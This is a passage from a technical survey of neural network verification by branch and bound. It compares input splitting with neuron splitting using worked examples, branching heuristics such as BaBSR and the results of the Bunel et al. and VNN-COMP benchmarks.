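The first neuron is always on. The second adds *y* − *x* when *y* > *x*, so the output is max(*x*, *y*), which never exceeds 1. The second neuron is unstable, and the upper edge of its triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2 on the output. However many times the square is cut, one box still has the point (1, 1) as its corner, and the line *y* = *x*, where the second neuron switches, runs through that box. If the box is a square of side *s*, the upper bound there is 1 + *s*/2, which is always above 1, so the search never finishes proving that the output stays at or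 below 1.

A single cut along the line *y* = *x* is enough to show that the output never exceeds 1, because the output is *y* on one side and *x* on the other, and neither exceeds 1. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, finds such cuts by dividing the input region where the linear lower and upper functions of an unstable neuron equal zero. This gives up to three parts, in which the neuron is certainly on, certainly off, or still undetermined.

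A slanted cut leaves parts that are no longer boxes aligned with the original axes. Anderson, Pailoor and Dillig's group had avoided such cuts in an earlier tool because intervals cannot represent these parts exactly.

*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) describes that tool, Charon. DCut avoids the problem by rotating the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut, which amounts to adding a linear layer in front of the network. A small linear program, involving only the inputs and the cuts made so far, finds the ranges of the new coordinates. DCut then computes bounds in both the old and the new coordinates and keeps whatever it proves in either. The max(*x*, *y*) example needs both. The pass in the rotated coordinates shows that the second neuron is on but still gives a bound of 3/2, and a further pass in the original coordinates uses that fact to tighten the bound to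 1.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal on 93.5% of the queries. In one case it finished with 64 proved subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the queries, because solving the linear programs takes time. Hjort and Rezine suspect that slanted cuts help most when a property depends on a strong relation between a few inputs.

### When the search is sure to stop

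Input splitting needs only bounds that tighten as the box shrinks, so it also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose neurons have no finite set of states like on and off to enumerate. Li and colleagues apply it to whole control systems, in which the function to verify combines networks with the equations of motion.

Halving input coordinates may never finish, because a box can always be halved again. If the minimum of *f* over the region is positive, the bounds eventually rise above zero everywhere, provided the cuts keep shrinking every box in all directions. If the minimum is negative, *f* is negative on a whole patch of inputs, and a fine enough search can find a point there. But the search can go on forever if the minimum is exactly zero, and can take too long if it is very close to zero. The minimum is exactly zero for the max(*x*, *y*) network, because its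 output reaches the limit of 1.

Anderson and colleagues resolved this by accepting a small tolerance δ. Charon first uses gradient descent to look for the point in a box where the correct label's lead over the other labels is smallest. The original version stopped if that lead was zero or negative. The modified version stops if the lead is at most δ, and returns the point as a *δ-counterexample*, an input at which the network violates the property or comes within δ of doing so. They proved that this version always terminates on a bounded region under two assumptions:

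1. Every cut reduces the diameter of both parts (the greatest distance between two of their points) by at least a fixed factor λ < 1.
2. The diameter of the computed output set is less than a constant *K* times the diameter of the input box.

After *n* cuts on a branch, a box of original diameter *D* has a diameter below λ^*n* *D*, and the outputs computed for it span less than *K*λ^*n* *D*. Once this span is small enough compared with δ, Charon can decide the box. If the lead at the point that gradient descent found is at most δ, Charon returns the point. If the lead there exceeds δ, the outputs vary too little for it to reach zero anywhere in the box, so the bounds prove the property. This guarantee is called δ-completeness. A returned point may have a small positive lead and so not violate the property, but when Charon reports that a property holds, it holds exactly.

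Always halving the longest side of the box satisfies the first assumption. Cutting anywhere away from the edge of the box is not enough, although Anderson and colleagues write that it is, because a rule that always halves the same side of a square never brings the diameter below the length of the other side. For a cube in *d* dimensions, halving one side multiplies the diameter by √(1 − 3/(4*d*)), which is about 0.92 for five inputs and 0.9995 for 784. Halving the longest side therefore guarantees that the search stops in both cases, but for an image the diameter shrinks too slowly for the guarantee to have practical value.

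Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, state that their tool is complete on ReLU networks when it splits either inputs or neurons, given unlimited time. For input splitting this does not always hold, because max(*x*, *y*) is a ReLU network on which halving never ends. Exact ties also occur in practice. To prove that a controlled system settles at a resting point, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. At the resting point its change is exactly zero, so no verifier can prove that the change is negative there. In their example, Li and colleagues ask the verifier to prove only that the expression for this change is below 10^-6.

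## What fixing a neuron achieves

Activation splitting divides a problem by fixing neurons' states and leaves the input box unchanged. It can split at most once for each unstable neuron, so exact ties do not prevent it from finishing.

When the verifier fixes an unstable neuron, the neuron's output is exactly 0 in the off case and exactly *z* in the on case, so its triangle relaxation is unnecessary in both cases. This is true however many inputs the network has. Halving the range of one input coordinate usually shrinks many triangles slightly and may remove none.

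Fixing a neuron also adds a constraint, *z* ≤ 0 or *z* ≥ 0, which matters as much as removing the triangle relaxation. For a neuron in the first layer, *z* is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the constraint cuts the box along a slanted plane that can involve every input. For a deeper neuron, the boundary between on and off may bend, so bound propagation supplies a linear constraint instead. If *z* ≤ *A*·*x* + *c* everywhere on the box, every input with *z* ≥ 0 also satisfies *A*·*x* + *c* ≥ 0.

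### One cut across every input

Let *s* = *x₁* + … + *x_d*, with each input in [−2, 2], and let

*y* = −ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(−*s*).

The property to prove is *y* > −2*d* − 1. With two inputs, the threshold is −5, and this is the running example in Bunel and colleagues. The property is true because *y* equals −|*s*| and |*s*| never exceeds 2*d*. Interval arithmetic bounds both *s* and −*s* within [−2*d*, 2*d*], which allows both ReLUs to reach 2*d* at once. The resulting lower bound on *y* is −4*d*, which is too low to prove the property.

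Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases. When it is off, it contributes nothing and the second neuron contributes at most 2*d*, so *y* ≥ −2*d*. When it is on, *s* ≥ 0, so −*s* ≤ 0 and the second neuron is off, which gives *y* = −*s* ≥ −2*d*. These two cases complete the proof for any *d*.

When the first neuron is on, the bound improves only if the verifier uses the constraint *s* ≥ 0. If it replaces the first ReLU by *s* but ignores the constraint, the second neuron can still reach 2*d*, and the bound stays at −4*d*. Splitting the second neuron as well does not help, because interval arithmetic still gives −4*d* when both neurons are on, even though this happens only where *s* = 0. No neurons are then left to split, and the property remains unproved although it is true.

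Input splitting needs 2^*d* boxes here. If *s* takes both positive and negative values in a box, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on *y* equal to minus the width of the range of *s*. That width starts at 4*d* and has to fall below 2*d* + 1. Each halving reduces it by at most 2, so after *d* − 1 halvings it is still at least 2*d* + 2. After *d* − 1 halvings *s* also still takes both signs, because its range starts as −2*d* to 2*d* and each halving moves either end by at most 2. Every box therefore needs at least *d* halvings, and halving each coordinate once is enough.

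The example isolates the mechanism, but a modern verifier would prove this property without splitting. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs above by (*s* + 2*d*)/2 and (−*s* + 2*d*)/2. The *s* terms cancel in the sum, leaving 2*d*, so the first bound is already −2*d*.

### How bound propagation uses the constraint

Early activation-splitting verifiers passed the split constraints to a linear-programming solver. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds them into bound propagation, which is much faster, by giving each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. Suppose *A*·*x* + *c* is a linear lower function for *f*, and the split requires *g*·*x* + *h* ≥ 0. At every input that satisfies the constraint, subtracting β(*g*·*x* + *h*) can only lower the function. The verifier can therefore minimise the new function over the whole box with the usual formula:

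(*A* − β*g*)·*a* + *c* − β*h* − ε(|*A₁* − β*g₁*| + … + |*A_d* − β*g_d*|).

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound on the subproblem, and β = 0 gives the bound without the constraint. In the on case of the example above, we need a lower bound on *s*, given *s* ≥ 0. The formula reduces to −2*d*|1 − β|, which is −2*d* at β = 0, −*d* at β = 1/2 and 0 at β = 1. The bound of 0 proves that the second neuron is off.

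The bound is a concave, piecewise-linear function of β, with a bend wherever a coefficient *Aᵢ* − β*gᵢ* crosses zero. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou et al.) proves that with a single constraint, the maximum of this function equals the exact constrained minimum, and finds it by sorting the bends by their β values. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

In a deep network, the multipliers enter during the backward pass, which starts from the output and rewrites the lower bound in terms of each earlier layer. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for a ReLU layer. If the current bound multiplies a neuron's output by *k*, the pass replaces that output with an expression in *z* as follows.

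| State of the neuron | New coefficient on *z* | Constant added |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and on | *k* | 0 |
| Stable and off | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed on by a split | *k* − β | 0 |
| Fixed off by a split | β | 0 |
| Unstable, *k* ≥ 0 | α*k*, with α between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Unstable, *k* < 0 | *ku*/(*u* − *l*) | *k* × the triangle's height |

The verifier then improves all the α and β values by gradient ascent. It can stop at any step, because every choice within the permitted ranges gives a sound bound.

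### Why the search must end

Once every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is a single linear function on the subproblem, and the split constraints are linear too. Minimising that function under those constraints is a linear program with no relaxation error, so solving it either proves the property on that subproblem or finds a real counterexample. If no input satisfies the constraints, the verifier discards the subproblem.

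A query with *U* unstable neurons thus produces at most 2^*U* final cases, and at most 2^(*U*+1) − 1 subproblems including the intermediate ones. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021) state the limit in *DEEPSPLIT* with the total number of ReLUs in the exponent, but neurons that are stable from the start need no split. The input dimension affects only the time to bound each subproblem. The max(*x*, *y*) network takes two cases, one for each state of its second neuron, whereas halving coordinates never finishes on it.

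The guarantee holds only if the bounds enforce the split constraints. *Beta-CROWN* includes a proof that bound propagation with optimised multipliers is complete once all unstable neurons are split. Ordinary bound propagation, by contrast, can fail to detect that a combination of neuron states is impossible.

No verifier can work through 2^*U* cases when *U* is in the hundreds, so a proof depends on pruning most branches early. As a rough guide, suppose all *U* triangles contribute equally to the error in the bound, and a proof requires removing a fifth of that error. With 100 unstable neurons, each branch needs 20 splits, and the search produces about a million final cases. With 200, each branch needs 40 splits, and the search produces about a trillion. Ferrari and colleagues similarly note that in large networks, each split achieves less as the number of unstable neurons grows.

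### Choosing the neuron

The contributions are rarely equal, so the choice of neuron matters a great deal. Trying every candidate would take up to two backward passes per neuron, or 9,608 passes if all 4,804 ReLUs of the MNIST benchmark network are unstable. Bunel and colleagues' BaBSR rule scores all of them in one pass.

The main part of the score comes from the last row of the table. An unstable neuron with a negative coefficient *k* lowers the bound by |*k*| times the height of its triangle, and splitting the neuron removes that loss. A neuron with bounds −1 and 3 has a triangle of height 0.75, so with *k* = −2 this part of its score is 1.5. The other part concerns the constant *b* that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. Fixing the neuron sets the slope that the pass applies to *z* to 0 or 1, which changes how much *b* contributes to the bound, and BaBSR uses the less favourable of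 the two changes. The score leaves out the effect of the new slope on earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer often improve the bound little, so BaBSR splits neurons in that layer only when all the other scores are small.

A triangle's height is its largest error, which may occur far from the inputs that block the proof. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) therefore measures the error at one point, the input where the linear lower bound reaches its minimum. The signs of the bound's coefficients identify this point without extra computation. In the paper's example, neuron A has bounds −2 and 18, neuron B has bounds −4 and 4, and they have equal weight in the output. At the chosen point, A's pre-activation is 8 and its relaxation is off by 1, while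 B's is 0 and its relaxation is off by 2. Splitting B removes twice as much error there, although A's range is wider.

In this example, a rule that chooses the widest range would pick the worse neuron, A. The main part of BaBSR's score favours B, because the triangles' heights are 1.8 for A and 2 for B, but a small change to A would make BaBSR choose A as well. If A's bounds are −4 and 16 and its pre-activation at the chosen point is 12, its triangle is 3.2 high but the error there is only 0.8, so the pointwise rule would still choose B. Li, Song and Li added their rule to α,β-CROWN and report smaller search trees and shorter running times than established rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

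Henriksen and Lomuscio criticise earlier scores for ignoring the indirect effect of fixing a neuron. Fixing a neuron removes its own error, but it also tightens the bounds on later neurons, which shrinks their triangles. They estimate this indirect effect from how much of a later neuron's bound is due to the error that the split removes. If that error contributes 0.5 to a later neuron's upper bound of 2, they assume that the split removes a quarter of the later neuron's own error. Their verifier was 10 to 100 times faster than the leading tools of the time and had 21–34% fewer timeouts. The score accounts for only part of this gain, because the verifier also encoded the split constraints more compactly and combined two kinds of bound propagation.

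### The bounds that stay fixed

A verifier gets the indirect effect only if it recomputes the hidden layers' bounds after each split, and on large networks it usually does not. *Beta-CROWN* computes them once, before the search. After a split, it changes only the split neuron's bounds, setting *l* or *u* to zero, and then recomputes the bound on the output. The other triangles stay the same size, so a split may not stabilise any other neuron, and in that case the number of unstable neurons falls by one per level.

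In principle the multipliers could tighten every hidden bound as well, but each hidden neuron needs its own lower and upper bounds, and hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Repeating the full propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, which would limit a sequential one-hour search to 360 subproblems. Keeping the linear functions from the first pass and re-evaluating them on a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds. This shortcut only helps if the box is smaller, so some recent verifiers first use the split constraints to shrink it. In the *s* example, the constraint *s* ≥ 0 would not shrink the box once there are two or more inputs, because each input can still take any value in [−2, 2] if the others compensate.

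On small networks, recomputing all the hidden bounds after every split is feasible and can be worth the time. Bunel and colleagues tested a verifier that does this with linear programs, but otherwise splits neurons in much the same way as Planet and uses the same relaxation. On ACAS Xu it solved many more properties than Planet within the same time. Planet may have run on a slower linear-programming solver, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit. When choosing which neuron to split, Ferrari and colleagues correct each candidate's expected improvement for the computation its split would require.

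### Many neurons on one input

Fixed hidden bounds hurt verification most when many neurons depend on a few inputs. Consider one input *x* in [0, 1] and a layer of 32 ReLUs whose inputs are *x* − 1/64, *x* − 3/64 and so on up to *x* − 63/64. The neurons switch on one at a time as *x* increases, so only 33 of the 2^32 on/off patterns can occur, from none on to all on. Suppose the property holds so narrowly that no bound proves it until every neuron in a subproblem is stable.

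Halving the range of *x* stabilises half of the neurons in each half. The 16 that switch in the right half are all off in the left half, and the 16 that switch in the left half are all on in the right half. The next four rounds of halving leave 8, 4, 2 and 1 unstable neurons per box, and a sixth leaves none. The search ends with 64 boxes after 127 bound computations.

Activation splitting does even better if the verifier updates the hidden bounds. Fixing the middle neuron then cuts the input range at that neuron's switching point, which also determines the state of every neuron whose switching point lies on the other side of the cut. The search visits only activation patterns that occur and finishes with 33 cases and 65 bound computations.

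Without updated hidden bounds, fixing one neuron leaves the triangles of the other 31 in place, so the verifier has to split all 32 on every branch that contains any inputs. If the multipliers enforce the split constraints in the output bound, the verifier can discard an impossible combination as soon as it appears. After *k* splits in a fixed order, *k* + 1 combinations are possible, each producing two subproblems. Over all 32 levels this takes 1,057 bound computations, about eight times as many as halving *x*. If the verifier ignores the constraints, it may try all 4.3 billion patterns and still fail, because it minimises each pattern's linear function over the whole range of *x*, including points where the pattern does not occur.

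A proof on one branch can also help on the others. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that turns each subproblem it proves into a linear constraint on the rest of the search. Each neuron has a variable *p* that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and the relaxation allows any value in between. If the verifier proves the case where neuron 20 is on and neuron 10 is off, it adds *p₂₀* ≤ *p₁₀* to every other subproblem, including those where it has split neither neuron. When the proved subproblem fixed many neurons, the verifier tries to drop those the proof did not need, since a constraint on fewer neurons excludes more combinations.

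## Tests of the rule: inputs for control networks, neurons for images

Verifiers commonly split inputs on control networks, which take only a few numbers, and split neurons on image classifiers.

1. Halving every input coordinate once produces 2^*d* boxes, so each extra input multiplies the work of input splitting.
2. Splitting every unstable neuron produces at most 2^*U* cases, whatever *d* is.
3. A verifier should therefore split inputs when *d* is small and neurons when *d* is large.

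Both premises describe worst cases, and a search that prunes early may need far fewer boxes or neuron cases. The conclusion also assumes that a proof by boxes is faster than a proof by neuron cases when there are few inputs, which neither premise states.

Bunel and colleagues tested this in 2020. They ran about ten verifiers on six sets of problems, using one core of a desktop processor and allowing two hours per property, or one hour on MNIST. Their running times are outdated because current verifiers bound thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. The comparison is still useful because several of the verifiers differ in only one respect.

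### Five inputs: ACAS Xu

Of 188 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB, the input splitter that tries a cut on every coordinate, settled 185 (98.40%) within an hour. Reluplex, which splits neurons, settled 149 (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB settled 149 in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

Results from the other verifiers in the test suggest that most of this gap has causes other than input splitting, so it is weaker support for splitting inputs when there are few of them than it looks. The table shows how each verifier splits the problem and its average time per subproblem on 20 of the properties. MIPplanet gives the whole problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which does its own branching on 0/1 variables, one for the state of each neuron.

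| Verifier | Splits | How it chooses | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | inputs | best of all trial cuts | 1.81 s |
| BaB | inputs | longest edge | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | neurons | first unstable neuron in the earliest possible layer | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | neurons | neuron it has had to correct most often | 0.30 s |
| MIPplanet | neurons | left to Gurobi | 0.017 s |
| Planet | neurons | no ranking | 0.0015 s |

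BaB and reluBaB both recompute all the hidden bounds with linear programs, and neither estimates which split would help most. The main difference between them is that BaB splits inputs and reluBaB splits neurons, and they performed about equally well. BaBSB differs from BaB only in how it picks the input coordinate to split, and its better choices cut the number of subproblems by about a factor of ten. On these networks, choosing a good split mattered much more than whether the method split inputs or neurons.

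Tighter bounds account for much of the remaining gap. reluBaB is the verifier mentioned earlier that beat Planet by recomputing its hidden bounds. Reluplex has a looser relaxation than both reluBaB and Planet because it replaces the sloping upper edge of the triangle with a flat line at *u*. For a neuron with bounds −4 and 4, it allows an output of 4 at *z* = 0, where the triangle allows 2. BaBSB won with tight bounds and few subproblems. At 1.81 seconds each, it could examine only about 2,000 in an hour, while Planet could examine about 2.4 million. Like Planet, Reluplex may also have run on a slower linear-programming solver.

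The test included no verifier that combined tight bounds with a good ranking of neurons. Bunel and colleagues did not run BaBSR, their own neuron-ranking method, on ACAS Xu, because it relies on rough bounds for hidden neurons, and tight bounds are worth computing on small networks. The 98.40% result therefore shows that well-chosen input splits beat poorly chosen neuron splits, but not whether well-chosen neuron splits would have done as well.

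Another test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It has 500 properties to verify, some of them very close to the line between true and false. Most verifiers settled all 500 in about ten seconds, and Planet and Reluplex were among the fastest. Neuron splitting was not at a disadvantage there, even though the network has few inputs. Only reluBaB was slow, probably because it recomputes every bound, which takes more time than such a shallow network requires.

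### 784 inputs: MNIST

For images, Bunel and colleagues used the 4,804-ReLU classifier described earlier and a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs, where solving one linear program takes 0.17 seconds instead of more than two. They first screened the verifiers on easy properties, those that MIPplanet could settle within 100 seconds.

BaBSB settled some of the easy properties but did much worse than MIPplanet, as the first premise predicts. It is also slowed by having to compute 1,568 trial bounds for each decision. But four verifiers that split neurons timed out on every property: Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify, a successor to ReluVal that ranks neurons by gradient. The only verifiers that kept up with MIPplanet were BaBSR and ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich that combines relaxations with the same kind of 0/1 program.

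A search that splits neurons can fail on images as completely as one that splits inputs. reluBaB fails because it takes too long to compute bounds, solving up to two linear programs for each hidden neuron in every subproblem. On the reduced network that could mean 2,452 programs. If each took 0.17 seconds, they would take about seven minutes, well past the 100-second limit, before the first split. Planet and Reluplex compute bounds quickly but choose neurons badly. BaBSR also uses loose bounds and splits each neuron in the same way, but Bunel and colleagues attribute its success to how it ranks neurons and to stopping early when it finds a counterexample.

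Bunel and colleagues then ran the three remaining verifiers on all the properties, 1,200 on the reduced network and 1,000 on the full one. On the reduced network, BaBSR was much faster than MIPplanet on easy properties, but the gap narrowed as the properties got harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest. On the full network, BaBSR led throughout. They suspect that BaBSR's score becomes a poor guide after many splits. On the full network, each linear program takes so much longer that the search reaches the time limit after less than a tenth as many splits, perhaps before the score has deteriorated.

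### Adding inputs while the neurons stay the same

Because the ACAS Xu and MNIST problems differ in much besides *d*, Bunel and colleagues also built a set of 27 problems called PCAMNIST. Each network takes as input the first *k* principal components of a digit image, the directions along which the images vary most, and predicts whether the digit is odd or even. The base network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. The problems vary one factor at a time, with input counts of 5, 10, 25, 100, 500 and 784.

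Running times rose with the number of inputs for almost all the verifiers, including those that split neurons. This is some evidence against the second premise, because all six networks in the sweep have 100 hidden neurons, so the maximum number of cases is 2^100 whether a network has 5 inputs or 784.

One reason is that more on/off patterns can occur as *d* grows. A single layer of 100 neurons can have at most about 79 million patterns with five inputs and 2^100 with 100 or more. More inputs can also raise *U* by widening the neurons' bounds and making more neurons unstable. The second premise is true as stated, but it does not imply that *d* has no effect on neuron splitting.

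The sweep is small, and its networks differ in more than input size because Bunel and colleagues trained a new one for each size. The network with 5 inputs classifies 87.3% of test images correctly and the one with 784 inputs classifies 98.64%, so they compute different functions. In the sweep, verification also took longer for wider networks and for properties that held or failed by a small margin, and it was easy when the margin was large.

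Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, measured what a single cut achieves as the number of inputs grows. (They are a different group from the developers of Charon.) Their networks have random weights, 100 hidden neurons, five outputs, and 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 100 inputs, each of which can move by 0.5. They cut the input region in two and recorded how much the bound improved, under two relaxations:

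- The linear relaxation is the triangle relaxation described earlier. Here the cut follows the boundary where one first-layer neuron switches, so it is a neuron split. The rule picks the neuron whose triangle height, weighted by its effect on the output, is largest, which is close to the main part of BaBSR's score.
- The semidefinite relaxation also constrains the products of pairs of values in the network. It gives tighter bounds, but its running time grows much faster with the size of the network. Here the cut halves the range of one input coordinate.

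The gain from the neuron cut stayed between 5% and 10% at every input size, while the gain from the coordinate cut shrank as the number of inputs grew. The theory in the same paper suggests why. Its worst-case error for the semidefinite relaxation is proportional to the largest absolute value that any input coordinate can take, so if two coordinates share that largest value, halving the range of one leaves the estimate unchanged.

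This result agrees with both premises, but the experiment does not compare the two cuts directly because they belong to different relaxations. The semidefinite bound starts out tighter, so a cut has less room to improve it. The experiment also tests only one network for each input size and weight distribution, and it stops after one cut, whereas a real search makes thousands.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the result depended heavily on which neuron the verifier cut. On a four-input classifier that identifies iris species from flower measurements, the linear relaxation without a cut failed to prove robustness for any of ten test points. One cut along the best neuron proved robustness for all ten, while a cut along the worst neuron did not change the bound. Anderson, Ma and colleagues also proved that finding the two-part cut that most reduces the actual error is NP-hard, so their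 rule minimises a worst-case estimate of the error instead.

### Few inputs, but neurons win

The last set in Bunel and colleagues' study, TwinStream, has 81 problems with 5, 10 or 25 inputs, small enough that the rule might favour input splitting. Each network subtracts the outputs of two identical copies of a smaller random network and adds a positive constant *m*. The output is therefore always *m*, and the property that it is positive always holds. MIPplanet did best on this set, and the two input splitters, BaB and BaBSB, did worst.

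A copy with a single neuron shows why. Let *s* = *x₁* + … + *x_d*, with every input in [−1, 1], and let

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s*) + *m*,

where the two ReLUs are separate neurons. The triangle relaxation treats their outputs as independent. At *s* = 0 it allows the first to be 0 while the second is *d*/2, so the lower bound is *m* − *d*/2. With ten inputs and *m* = 1, this is −4. Halving every coordinate twice produces 1,048,576 boxes, and 540,594 of them still have a negative bound, because *s* changes sign inside them and the relaxation again lets the two outputs drift apart.

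Splitting one neuron into its on and off cases completes the proof, however many inputs there are. If the first neuron is on, then *s* ≥ 0, so the second is on too and *f* = *s* − *s* + *m* = *m*. If the first is off, the second is off too, and *f* is again *m*. The triangle relaxation needed no splits in the earlier example with ReLU(*s*) and ReLU(−*s*), but here it needs one to link the two neurons.

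Some of the neuron splitters that Bunel and colleagues built did poorly on TwinStream. reluBaB lost time recomputing all its bounds. BaBSR ranked neurons badly because its score assumes that fixing one neuron leaves the others unchanged, but when neurons are highly correlated, fixing one may fix several others. A variant called BaBSRL, which uses linear programs to recompute the bounds of one layer per split, beat both. TwinStream's networks are artificial and have random weights, so the results show that correlation can reverse the rule, but they don't show how often it does so in trained networks.

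Results on trained control networks are more even. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, ran both kinds of split in the same tool, with the same bound propagation. Unlike an ordinary verifier, the tool looks for the part of the input region where the property holds and describes it as a set of non-overlapping pieces with flat faces. It keeps splitting until the pieces cover at least 75% of that part. The three networks control simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft on the moon, and steering one aircraft to join another.

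| Task | Inputs | Pieces, input splitting | Pieces, neuron splitting | Time, input splitting | Time, neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

Input splitting needed far fewer pieces every time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how many neurons one input cut can stabilise at once. Neuron splitting was still more than twice as fast on Lunarlander.

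The time per piece explains the reversal. In all three tasks, each piece from input splitting took roughly 9 to 12 times as long as a piece from neuron splitting, because the tool tries a cut on every input, computes the resulting pieces, and keeps the best cut. To choose a neuron, it passes sample points through the network once. Input splitting was therefore faster overall only where it needed less than about a tenth as many pieces. It needed about a thirty-fifth as many on Cartpole and about a hundredth on Dubinsrejoin, but more than a quarter on Lunarlander. Zhang and colleagues split neurons on MNIST images because trying all 784 inputs would take hundreds of parallel computations and could exceed a graphics processor's memory.

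The comparison depends on the rules for selecting inputs and neurons as well as on which of the two is split. The neuron rule picks the neuron that divides the region most evenly by volume, which suits covering a region but might not suit searching for one worst point. The result on Lunarlander might also have been reversed if the rule for choosing inputs had required less computation.

### Path enumeration

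Path enumeration on ACAS Xu itself is the clearest counterexample to the assumption that splitting the input region into boxes works better when a network has few inputs. The method splits only on neurons, but it takes full advantage of the small number of inputs. It starts with the whole input region and carries sets of inputs through the network one neuron at a time.

1. Solve small linear programs to find the lowest and highest pre-activation of the neuron over the current set.
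2. If the sign is the same throughout, record the neuron as on or off and go to the next one.
3. If the sign changes, cut the set in two along the plane where the pre-activation is zero, and continue with each part separately.
4. When a set reaches the output, the network is linear on it, so one more linear program settles the property there.

The method needs no relaxation, because every neuron's state is known on each set before the method moves to the next layer. The linear programs can be written in terms of the inputs alone, so on ACAS Xu they have only five variables. The final sets are the linear pieces inside the region, so the method is a practical counterpart of the piece-listing algorithms used in the worst-case analysis.

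Stanley Bak and colleagues published an optimised version in 2020 and found that it was often the fastest method on the harder ACAS Xu queries, ahead of tools that relax the network and then refine the relaxation. Bak's group at Stony Brook University develops the verifier nnenum, which adds several levels of relaxation and can often avoid exact enumeration as a result.

The number of pieces may be enormous on images, so the number of inputs matters for this neuron splitter too, even though it never halves an input range.

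### Where the two benchmarks stand now

ACAS Xu and image classifiers both remain in the annual competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The larger image benchmarks in the main track were CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which had 3,072 and 9,408 inputs, networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both and removed the images that a simple pass of bound propagation could verify, so that the rest would be harder.

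The main track had 16 benchmarks. The best tool on each received 100 points, and the other tools' scores were scaled in proportion.

| Place | Tool | Score | Benchmarks entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 16 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 16 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 15 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 14 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 15 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 11 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 |

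The organisers also computed the scores with a tolerance of 10^-6 when checking counterexamples, because rounding errors made some of them valid on one machine and invalid on another. Under that scoring, α,β-CROWN received the full 1,600 points, so it had or tied for the best score on all 16 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

α,β-CROWN achieves this with both kinds of split. It halves inputs on ACAS Xu and splits neurons on the image classifiers, which is the rule in its usual form. PyRAT, as noted earlier, follows the same rule. The other tools depart from it in different ways. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at the same time, and it entered ACAS Xu as well as both of the larger image benchmarks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from logic solvers in which a contradiction on one branch rules out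 similar branches elsewhere. nnenum entered ACAS Xu but neither CIFAR-100 nor TinyImageNet, and its sixth place partly reflects the five benchmarks it skipped.

These rankings cannot isolate the effect of the split, because the tools also differ in their bounds, their hardware and their searches for counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on the same basic design, branch and bound with linear bound propagation on a graphics processor. The teams also chose their tools' parameters before the organisers released the test instances, so a team could decide in advance which split to use on each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool authors again supplied their own parameters at the next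 competition, in July 2026.

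## Large inputs with only a few quantities free to vary

Verifiers usually split neurons rather than inputs on image classifiers because halving the range of one pixel in 784 helps so little. That reasoning depends on how many pixels can vary independently, not on the size of the network's input. A query on the same classifier might let only one pixel change, or let all of them change together according to a single brightness setting. In both cases only one quantity is free to vary, and halving its range works as it would on a network with a single input.

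### Queries that fix most of the inputs

Even on small control networks, some queries fix some of the inputs, as the fourth ACAS Xu property does with the intruder's heading. In the query where ReluVal located the change from safe to unsafe, only the distance varied, so ReluVal could divide it into pieces about 0.04 feet wide. Dividing two inputs into as many pieces each would produce about 69 billion boxes.

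The verification competition has larger examples. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark of convolutional networks that read 400 to 800 sensor measurements and predict how long an aircraft component will last. Its robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of the measurements vary, by 5% to 40%. Kaulen and colleagues report that six of the seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2025. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, with queries that let anywhere from one pixel to all of them vary. nnenum, which did not enter the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet benchmarks, settled 15 of the 18 instances. The results do not break the instances down by number of free pixels, so it is unclear whether the three it missed had the most.

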